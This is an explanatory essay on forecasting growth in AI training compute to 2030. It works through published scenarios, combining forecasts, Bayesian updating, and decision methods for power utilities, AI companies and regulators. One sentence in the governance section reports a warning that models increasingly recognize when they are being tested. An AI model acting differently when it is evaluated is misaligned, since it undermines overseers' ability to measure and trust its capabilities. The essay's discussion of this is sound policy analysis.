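Growth in training compute can slow without any shortage, because developers may prefer to release their products sooner. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, which Edelman expected to slow because developers had little reason to keep making their training runs longer. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the largest run's effective compute would grow 3,200-fold to 6,600-fold in four years, compared with 51,000-fold on the old trend.

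If forecasters count anything that slows growth as a blocker, including this, then "growth will continue unless something blocks it" is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

Growth can also reach 10,000 despite a blocker, if algorithms improve fast enough to make up for a shortage of power.

### Published scenarios for 2030

Scenarios are another way to describe the range. Each is a consistent story about how several uncertain things could turn out together, so it can include links between blockers that a list of separate probabilities leaves out.

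Bengio and colleagues write that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times as much physical compute as those of early 2026. They put algorithmic progress at 2-fold to 6-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute would grow between 100,000-fold and 24 million-fold over five years.

They use four scenarios for what AI might be able to do by then, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts and extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. For software tasks, they started from a length of 137 minutes and assumed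 it would double every seven months.

In the stalled scenario, task length doubles once more and stops. In the slow scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the accelerating scenario, each takes 10% less time. Hobbs and colleagues describe the 10% as relatively arbitrary and show how the forecast changes with other values. The level of ability that the accelerating scenario reaches in about 2030 would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, but in 2034 if it took 3% less. With no acceleration, it would arrive in 2037.

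The scenarios use evidence up to October 2025, and progress in software has already overtaken two of them. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In the stalled scenario, models never manage tasks that take a person more than five hours, and in the slow one they reach 40-hour tasks only in about mid-2029. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since 2025. The scenarios also cover robotics and social skills, where AI may not have improved as fast.

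The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates scenarios that British officials first developed in 2023. For the original set, they chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most varied and informative. The new set has six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

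Two of the five new scenarios have slower progress, two continue the current pace, and one has a rapid takeoff. In one slow scenario, "Slow Burn", a market correction comes in 2028, and limits on compute, data and current model designs slow progress after that year. In the other, "Open Frontier", geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce.

Even the lowest capability setting assumes that AI in 2030 is substantially better than in mid-2026, so this set has no equivalent of the OECD's stalled scenario. The lowest setting may still be too low in places. It assumes that AI in 2030 can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own, but by late 2026 AI systems were already proving long-standing conjectures in mathematics.

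Neither set of scenarios includes likelihoods. Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great to estimate them, and the Government Office for Science considers them outside its scope. Neither set specifies how much effective compute each scenario needs, so 10,000-fold growth doesn't correspond to any one of them.

### Scenarios with numbers attached

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines scenarios with ranges. The largest computing cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median one and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI checked how much power all the training runs together would need. It found the total for 2030 unreasonably high in two scenarios and reduced the investment in both.

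Each scenario has its own 80% interval for the number of large models. The intervals cover uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and how developers divide compute among models, but not about investment, the total number of models or how many come close to the largest. Each interval is therefore much too narrow to use as an overall forecast.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average economist gave slow progress a 38.6% chance and moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance.

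The survey also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario. If progress is rapid, economists expect the American economy to be growing 3.5% a year by 2050 and the share of adults in the labor force to have fallen from 62% to 55%. Asking the two questions separately let Karger and colleagues compare the sources of disagreement. Experts disagreed about the long-run economic effects mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. A better forecast of compute would therefore resolve only a small part of that disagreement.

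| Scenarios | Number | What sets them apart | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | 4 | Pace of AI progress | None |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | 5 | Six uncertainties | None |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | 3 | Investment and number of models | Only within each scenario |
| Karger and colleagues, March 2026 | 3 | AI capability in 2030 | Yes |

Some published figures look like probabilities but aren't. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP, the forecasting panel, asked experts to predict what share of its members will choose each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress. An expert would answer 23% if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, but also if they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it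 and a 77% chance that nobody would. The answer therefore doesn't show how likely the expert thinks it is that most of the panel will choose rapid progress.

Forecasts based on a few people's guesses may also look more reliable than they are. The forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute wrote four scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop to forecast related questions. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organizers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

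### Combining models

Genewein and colleagues recommend using several quantitative models, revising them often and combining their forecasts. How forecasters combine them matters. The example below uses three models of growth in effective compute from 2026 to 2030, with invented weights.

| Model | Growth a year | Median after four years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power limits physical compute | 5.7-fold | 1,000 | 30% |
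| The trend continues | 10-fold | 10,000 | 50% |
| AI speeds up research | 20-fold | 160,000 | 20% |

Averaging the models' probabilities is better than averaging their medians. The average of the medians on a logarithmic scale is about 8,700, which is close to 10,000 but will be far off if the first or third model is right. If each model could be wrong by a factor of 4 either way, averaging the probabilities gives a combined 80% range of about 600 to 165,000 and about a 45% chance of reaching 10,000. That chance depends heavily on the models' weights. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the first model to the third raises it to about 55%.

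A forecaster who combines experts' forecasts by averaging only their best guesses loses information about how much the experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is.

Combining forecasts works only if the models or people making them make different mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that began on April 20, experts, superforecasters and the public predicted the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. AI reached three hours well before the end of the year, so the groups' close agreement didn't mean their forecasts were accurate.

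Models of effective compute often share mistakes too, because so many of them take their growth rates from Epoch AI.

### Updating on one observation

Bayes' rule says how much a new observation should change a probability. For two competing hypotheses,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under the first ÷ chance under the second)

Epoch AI's estimate of growth in chip sales fell from 3.3-fold a year to 2.5-fold. Before that, a forecaster might have thought it equally likely that chip supply would grow 3.3-fold or 2.5-fold a year to 2030. The forecaster might put the chance of seeing an estimate near 2.5 at 60% if supply is on the slower path, and at 30% if it is on the faster path, since sales could be in a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

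The odds of the faster path fall from 1:1 to 1:2, so its probability falls from 50% to 33%. If effective compute has a 60% chance of growing 10,000-fold on the faster path and a 20% chance on the slower one, the overall chance drops from 40% to 33%. This modest change is appropriate because the slowdown isn't statistically significant.

Growth in the total stock of chips has also slowed, to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Analysts calculate the stock by adding up sales, so this is mostly the same evidence as the sales figures. A forecaster who updated again, lowering the probability of the faster path to 20%, would mostly be counting that evidence twice.

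The 60% and 30% are guesses, and a forecaster who chooses them after seeing the data can justify almost any conclusion, so it is safer to choose them beforehand. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked participants how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed, and how their answers would change after hypothetical test results.

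According to Bengio and colleagues, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The 18% seems to be the superforecasters' figure, in which case such a result would multiply their odds by about 2.5. If AI does outperform researchers on such projects, anyone can check whether the superforecasters update by that much.

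### Should anyone assign probabilities at all?

The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A life insurer faces risk, because millions of past deaths show how often people die at each age. AI forecasters have no comparable record of many earlier decades in which AI developed as it is developing now. The office argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Planners call it deep uncertainty when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

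The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed widely. They also raised the possibility of developments that nobody has thought of yet, which no list of blockers can include.

In the worked example above, the mean of 104,000 depends on outcomes above 160,000, for which there is hardly any evidence. If growth could never exceed 20-fold a year, the mean would fall to about 36,000, while the median and the 80% range would stay the same. Forecasters could therefore agree on everything they can observe and still give means that differ threefold.

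The usual reply is that people who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway. The Government Office for Science writes that AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only the three in which progress continues or accelerates. That may have been a sensible way to stress-test its policies, but plans based only on those three give slow progress no weight. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave it 38.6% on average. A reader who treats all five British scenarios as equally likely gives it 40%, only because two of the five describe slow progress.

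Forecasters can learn much more from a stated probability than from a scenario described only as plausible, because they can check whether the probability was well calibrated. Todd's FrontierMath forecast, for example, was far too low, and because it was a number, Todd could work out why.

The calculations above put the chance of 10,000-fold growth anywhere from about a third to just over half, depending on assumptions that nobody can check yet. That range is too wide for fine calculations, but it is enough to reject a plan that works only if growth reaches 10,000-fold or only if it falls short.

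The objection is strongest for the extreme outcomes and for what AI will be able to do in 2030, and much weaker for chip sales in 2027. Analysts have several years of sales data, most of the factories that will make the chips already exist, and a probability given now can be checked within about a year.

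## How should one plan when the scenarios diverge?

Power companies, AI developers and governments have to commit to plans before forecasters agree. A large power transformer takes two to four years to arrive, and over four years the highest plausible growth in effective compute is more than a hundred times the lowest. Several methods exist for deciding under such uncertainty, and they can lead to different plans from the same facts.

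### A power investment in three futures

Suppose a power company expects data centers to move into its area. It can build 5 GW of capacity now. It can build 2 GW and secure the right to expand by buying extra land, getting permits and reserving turbines. Or it can wait. The payoffs in the table are invented and can be read as billions of dollars over the life of the plants.

| Plan | Growth continues | Growth slows | Growth stalls | Largest regret | Expected value at 60/25/15% | Expected value at 80/12/8% |
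|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 5 GW now | 10 | −4 | −9 | 9 | 3.65 | 6.8 |
| Build 2 GW, secure the right to expand | 7 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Wait | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.45 | 1.7 |

Expected value is the standard method. The planner multiplies each payoff by the probability of that future and adds the results. With probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, the staged plan in the middle row comes to

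0.6 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × (−3) = 4.5

and beats the other two. With 80%, 12% and 8%, building everything now wins instead.

The two calculations assumed the same plants and customers. The ranking flipped only because one forecaster was more confident than the other, and nobody can yet show which of them is right. But the planner doesn't need an exact probability. Building now is the better choice only if the chance that growth continues is above roughly 67% to 70%, however the rest divides between a slowdown and a stall. Forecasters who put that chance at 35% and 60% would both choose the staged plan.

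The result also depends on what "growth continues" means. If the investment pays off only when effective compute grows 10,000-fold, the estimates of a third to just over half are well below the threshold. But 80% may be reasonable if the investment pays off whenever data centers keep expanding at today's pace.

Wrongly choosing to build now costs an average of 0.85 if the lower probabilities are right, and wrongly choosing the staged plan costs about the same, 1.1, if the higher ones are right. But if progress stalls, building now loses 9 and the staged plan loses 3, so a company that would go bankrupt if it lost 9 shouldn't choose by the average alone.

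The table also shows the most a better forecast could be worth. A planner who knew which scenario would occur would pick the best plan in each column, for an expected value of 6.75 at the lower probabilities. That is 2.25 more than the staged plan, so the company should give up no more than 2.25 for any amount of research or delay.

### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. For each future, the planner calculates

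regret = payoff of the best plan in that future − payoff of the chosen plan

and then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The staged plan wins easily, with 3 against 8 and 9. The method goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, called the quantity "loss", because he found the word "regret" too emotional.

Savage used the example of a ladder to explain why the rule should compare plans within each future rather than by their worst payoffs. A person suspects that an old ladder is defective. A new one costs 1. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it breaks. Someone who only wants to avoid the worst payoff will throw the ladder away, however many tests it passes. In the power example, that person would always wait, even if a stall were almost impossible. Regret also includes the gains missed through caution, so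 waiting scores 8.

Savage saw minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about their own probabilities, not as a way to find the best plan. He found it acceptable mainly when the chosen plan's largest possible regret is small compared with that of the other serious options. The staged plan meets that condition.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which plan is best under the rule, a weakness that Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Suppose someone proposes building 10 GW now, with payoffs of 18, −10 and −20. Its largest regret is 20, so the company rejects it. But listing it raises the best possible payoff under continued growth from 10 to 18, which raises the largest regret of the staged plan to 11. Building 5 GW still has a largest regret of 9, so it becomes the company's choice. Anyone who can add extreme proposals to the list can therefore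 influence the decision.

A version of the rule for groups has a similar flaw. Suppose the company's directors must choose one plan, and some believe the 60% forecast while others believe the 80% forecast. The staged plan falls 1.1 short of the best plan under the optimists' forecast, and building now falls 0.85 short under the others' forecast, so the rule recommends building now. It would do so even if nine directors out of ten preferred the staged plan, a feature Savage called "flagrantly undemocratic."

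### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Three futures are too few for a decision. In RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making, which uses a computer to test plans against hundreds to millions of futures. They looked for plans that do reasonably well across most of these futures, even if a different plan would do better in any given one. Their definition of deep uncertainty also covers cases where people can't agree on how to value the outcomes.

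The analysts list the available actions, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the possible relationships between them. A program then generates futures and calculates each plan's regret in each one. The analysts search for futures in which the leading plan does badly, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They include some futures that may be impossible, because leaving out an important future does more harm than including an impossible one.

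Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development over the 21st century. They rejected several plans before arriving at one that sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts policy every year to meet them, unless the cost gets too high. They then asked RAND experts to invent surprises and tested the plan against those too.

The same kind of search shows that the staged power plan's weak point is its payoff of 7 under continued growth, which assumes that the company can expand in time. If the reserved turbines arrive late or the permits lapse, that payoff might be 5. Building everything now would then have the higher expected value even at a 60% chance of continued growth. At that probability, the two plans have equal expected value when the staged plan's payoff under continued growth is about 5.6. The company should therefore spend more effort checking its right to expand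 than refining its forecast.

Robustness isn't the right goal for everyone. RAND gives the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for great wealth. They care most about the few futures with huge gains and aren't interested in a plan that does tolerably in every future. Some AI investors probably think this way, so a utility and its largest customer may disagree about a plan even if they share a forecast.

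### Plans that change course

The staged plan does well because it leaves part of the decision until later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan a sequence of such decisions. Each action has a tipping point, at which it no longer meets the planner's goals. The date of that point, called the action's sell-by date, varies with the scenario. A map like a subway map shows which actions the planner can switch to at each tipping point and which routes an earlier choice has closed.

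The method was tried on the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, where the goal was to prevent floods for 100 years and keep water shortages to about one year in ten. Existing policy would probably be enough for about 30 years, and improvements could add another ten. After that, the Dutch could either let a large lake, the IJsselmeer, rise with the sea or keep it at its current level with much bigger pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water.

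The planner doesn't need to know the sell-by date exactly, but does need a signpost, a quantity to monitor, and a trigger, the value at which to act. When demand grows exponentially, the trigger has to allow for the time that the next action takes:

trigger = capacity ÷ (yearly growth)^(lead time in years)

Suppose a utility has 2 GW available for data centers, which now use 0.5 GW, and an expansion takes two years. If their demand grows 1.4-fold a year, the utility should order the expansion when they use 1 GW, about two years from now. If demand grows 1.9-fold a year, it should order when they use 0.55 GW, about two months from now. With the faster growth and a four-year lead time, it should have ordered when they used 0.15 GW, so it is already too late. Land, permits and turbine reservations are valuable because they shorten the lead time, so the utility can watch demand for longer before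 deciding.

Economists call this kind of flexibility a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, showed how to value it using the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one product a year forever. The product sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

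A company that builds today can expect revenue worth $1,100, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit in today's money is

0.5 × ($1,650 − $800) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $386

Waiting is worth $86 more because the company avoids building a factory it would have regretted. The usual rule, to invest whenever expected revenue exceeds cost, leaves out the value of the option to wait, which the company gives up by building. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) explains this idea for general readers.

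Waiting isn't always better. Pindyck calculated that the company should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the revenue it would lose by waiting is then worth more than the option to wait. He also noted that a company may have to move quickly if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one company.

What AI companies want to buy may also get more expensive while they wait. If the cost of Pindyck's factory rises about 24% by next year, to $990, waiting is worth no more than building today. AI chip rents rose even more than that in early 2026. The comparison is imperfect because higher rents also increase what chip owners earn, but it shows why so few AI companies have chosen to wait.

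### Utilities and regulators

A utility that builds too little must turn customers away or risk shortages. If it builds too much, its other customers may pay for the unused plants for decades. Its main information about future demand is connection requests, most of which will never lead to a data center.

Planners can start by discounting each request by its chance of going ahead, but the resulting average can mislead. Suppose a utility has ten requests for 1 GW each, and each has a 20% chance of going ahead. Its expected demand is 2 GW. If the projects are independent, there is an 11% chance that none goes ahead and a 12% chance that at least four do. If all ten depend on one company's expansion plans, the utility will need either 10 GW or nothing, so planning for 2 GW would be wrong either way.

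Deposits make the requests more informative. If each application needs a $50 million deposit, which the utility keeps unless the developer builds, a developer who applies in ten places and builds in one loses $450 million. Most developers would then apply in only one or two places.

A large-load tariff goes further. Under this special contract, very large customers typically pay for a minimum amount of power for years, whether or not they use it, and pay a fee if they leave early. The 2025 Texas law on large new customers has a similar aim.

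Such guarantees can change the best plan more than a better forecast would. Suppose customers agree to cover two-thirds of any loss in the earlier table. Building 5 GW now would return 10, −1.3 and −3, and the staged plan would lose 1 in a stall. At the 60% forecast, building now has an expected value of 5.2 and the staged plan 4.8. The staged plan still has the smaller maximum regret, at 3 compared with 4.3 for building now.

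The guarantee moves the loss to the AI company, which may be better placed to judge its own demand but could also go bankrupt. A regulator therefore has to check whether the company could pay in a stall, when every AI company would be short of money at once.

### AI companies

Anthropic has accepted a lot of this risk. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade by October 2026, and had to pay about 80% of its obligations whether or not it used the capacity. A month later, Ghaffary and Forgash's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (2026) put its commitments at nearly $901 billion, with about $71 billion due in the year to September 2027.

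Anthropic has to reserve data centers a year or two before it uses them, Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue but earned only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt, and "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent it. Growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold would be enough to bankrupt it.

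He gave a simplified example of smaller errors. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half for research and training, and serves customers with the other half, which brings in $150 billion of revenue and leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, but it has $75 billion of computing left for research. If they want $240 billion worth, profit rises to $140 billion, but only $20 billion of computing is left for research. A company that orders too little computing is therefore very profitable for a while and may then fall behind.

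Amodei's rule, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*, is to buy only as much computing as Anthropic could pay for in a 10th-percentile scenario, meaning that nine out of ten outcomes would be better. Suppose a company with $80 billion of revenue expects it to triple each year, with a 10% chance that it grows less than 1.5-fold a year and a 10% chance that it grows more than sixfold. After two years at a constant rate, its revenue would be $180 billion at the 10th percentile and $720 billion in the middle case. Under the rule, the company would commit to at most $180 billion a year of computing.

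Good profit margins make this less restrictive than it looks. In Amodei's example, each dollar of computing for customers supports $3 of revenue, so $180 billion of computing would support $270 billion of revenue if half of it were reserved for research, and $540 billion if none were. The company would survive the bad case but couldn't serve all its customers in the middle case unless its models became cheaper to run.

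According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on computing was about four times as high. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Even so, customer demand has consistently exceeded the company's available computing, according to its filing. Its annualized revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, which put it close to the tenfold growth that Amodei had been unwilling to bet on. One good year doesn't prove the rule wrong, since a plan that protects against bad outcomes will look too cautious whenever they don't happen.

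Anthropic's position has since become riskier. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than the company's annualized revenue in October. According to Observer, Anthropic's deal for SpaceX's computing could cost up to $84.5 billion, but the company can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice. This makes the deal a large real option, but suppliers rarely offer such terms when they have other buyers waiting.

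A company can also spend a little now to keep the option of expanding quickly. Epoch AI points out that a developer can start applying for permits before it has raised the money for a data center. The data center then opens sooner if the developer raises the money, and the developer loses little if it doesn't.

### Governments

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" when governments face it. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur if it waits for conclusive evidence.

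Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should act early to keep their options open. They may not want to restrain AI now, but they might later, and by then they may no longer be able to. They could preserve that ability at a relatively small cost by tracking AI chips and keeping large clusters in data centers they can monitor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, so training is much easier to control than use.

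Barnett's argument depends on which steps people can undo. He thinks governments could reverse a failure of chip monitoring but would find it almost impossible to reverse the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of a better algorithm. People may not recognize the "point of no return" until they have passed it. A signpost doesn't help in that case, so he recommends being conservative.

Governments also need rules that stay useful as computing grows. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 projection ranged from 61 models in the conservative scenario to 528 in the aggressive one. A regulator who wants to examine every model above the threshold closely would have to keep raising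 it.

Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 1e26 FLOP in four years will be about as capable as one trained with 8e27 FLOP today. To keep covering models of the same ability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold from 1e26 to about 1.2e24 FLOP. A fixed threshold therefore can't keep both the regulator's workload and the level of risk constant.

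One alternative is a relative threshold, which covers models that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Epoch AI expects only about 11 such models in 2030, with 3 and 56 in the other two scenarios. A relative threshold suits a regulator who mainly wants to see new abilities as they appear. But a model that was dangerous in 2027 would still be dangerous in 2030, when it might be far too small for the rule to cover.

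A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, for example by requiring stronger security once it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, but it depends on good tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A sensible compromise might use the amount of computing to decide which models to test, use the test results to decide which rules apply, and set a date for revising both.

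### Signposts and triggers

The table gives possible signposts for the three kinds of planner. The current values are real, but the triggers are illustrative, and each planner would have to set its own to fit its costs and lead times.

| Signpost | Value in late 2026 | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Above 3.3-fold for a year | Power company uses its right to expand |
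| The same | The same | Below 1.6-fold for a year | Power company stops at 2 GW |
| Connection requests in Texas | 66 GW in the top tier, out of 474 GW | Requests with deposits exceed spare capacity | Utility orders transformers |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue | $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month | Growth below twofold a year for six months | AI company signs only contracts it can cancel |
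| Pace of model improvement at Anthropic | About twice that of a year earlier | The whole field keeps up this pace for a year | Government brings planned safeguards forward |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP | About 30 projected for the start of 2027 | More than the regulator can examine | Regulator revises its threshold |

A good signpost changes before the decision is due, and the people it affects can't easily manipulate it. Chip sales meet both criteria fairly well. Requests for grid connections are easy to manipulate when they are unpaid. The pace of improvement at one company is informative but hard for outsiders to check.

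Planners also have to choose how much confirmation to wait for. A single quarter of chip sales may reflect only the launch of a new chip, so a trigger that needs a full year of data will give fewer false alarms. But if demand grows 1.9-fold a year, it rises by 38% in six months of waiting. A planner with a long lead time has to accept more false alarms, or keep the first response cheap enough that they don't matter much.

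Writing down the triggers and actions beforehand helps because once a company has spent billions on a site, its managers have good reasons to describe any slowdown as temporary. Haasnoot and colleagues also include a trigger for starting over when the assumptions behind the whole plan have clearly failed.

### Planning for the fastest case or the middle one

Some people think planners should prepare for the fastest plausible growth, because forecasters have recently underestimated AI and a government or company that prepares too late may not get another chance. Barnett makes this argument for governments, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast Patel made a version of it for companies. He said that if Amodei really expects AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029 at the latest.

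Amodei answered that being a year too early could destroy the company. He also thought the industry as a whole was already close to what Patel wanted. By his rough mental arithmetic, it was building 10 to 15 GW in 2026 and might build 300 GW in 2029 alone. The 2029 figure is more than three times what the IEA expects data centers to add for AI by the end of the decade, so a utility that plans with the IEA's figure and an AI company that plans with Amodei's would be relying on incompatible forecasts.

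Others would plan for the middle of the range, because early commitments are expensive too. American power companies learned this when they overbuilt around the turn of the century. Early regulation can also do damage if it ties officials and companies to safeguards that don't work and are hard to repeal.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the two sides talk about the same decision. Preparing for a fast case makes sense on average if

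probability of the fast case > cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would avoid

If a chip-tracking system costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 20 in the fast case, it is worth having even if that case has only a 6% chance. Building 5 GW now instead of following the staged plan gains 3 if growth continues and loses 6 or 7 if it doesn't, so it is worth doing only if the chance of continued growth is almost 70%. A government could therefore reasonably prepare its chip tracking for the fastest case and its power grid for the middle one.

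The formula is less helpful when people disagree about the size of the loss. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction can justify almost any precaution, however low the probability, while someone who doubts this will see the same precaution as a waste. RAND notes that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters for the same reason. Better data on chip sales won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what AI could do and not about how fast AI is growing.

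Chip factories and long transmission lines pose a different problem. They are expensive, few people would call them safeguards, and they take so long to build that every signpost comes too late to guide the decision. To open a factory in 2031, a planner has to decide in 2026 or 2027 whether to bet on the fast case, and can at most share the loss with the customers who asked for the factory if the bet fails.
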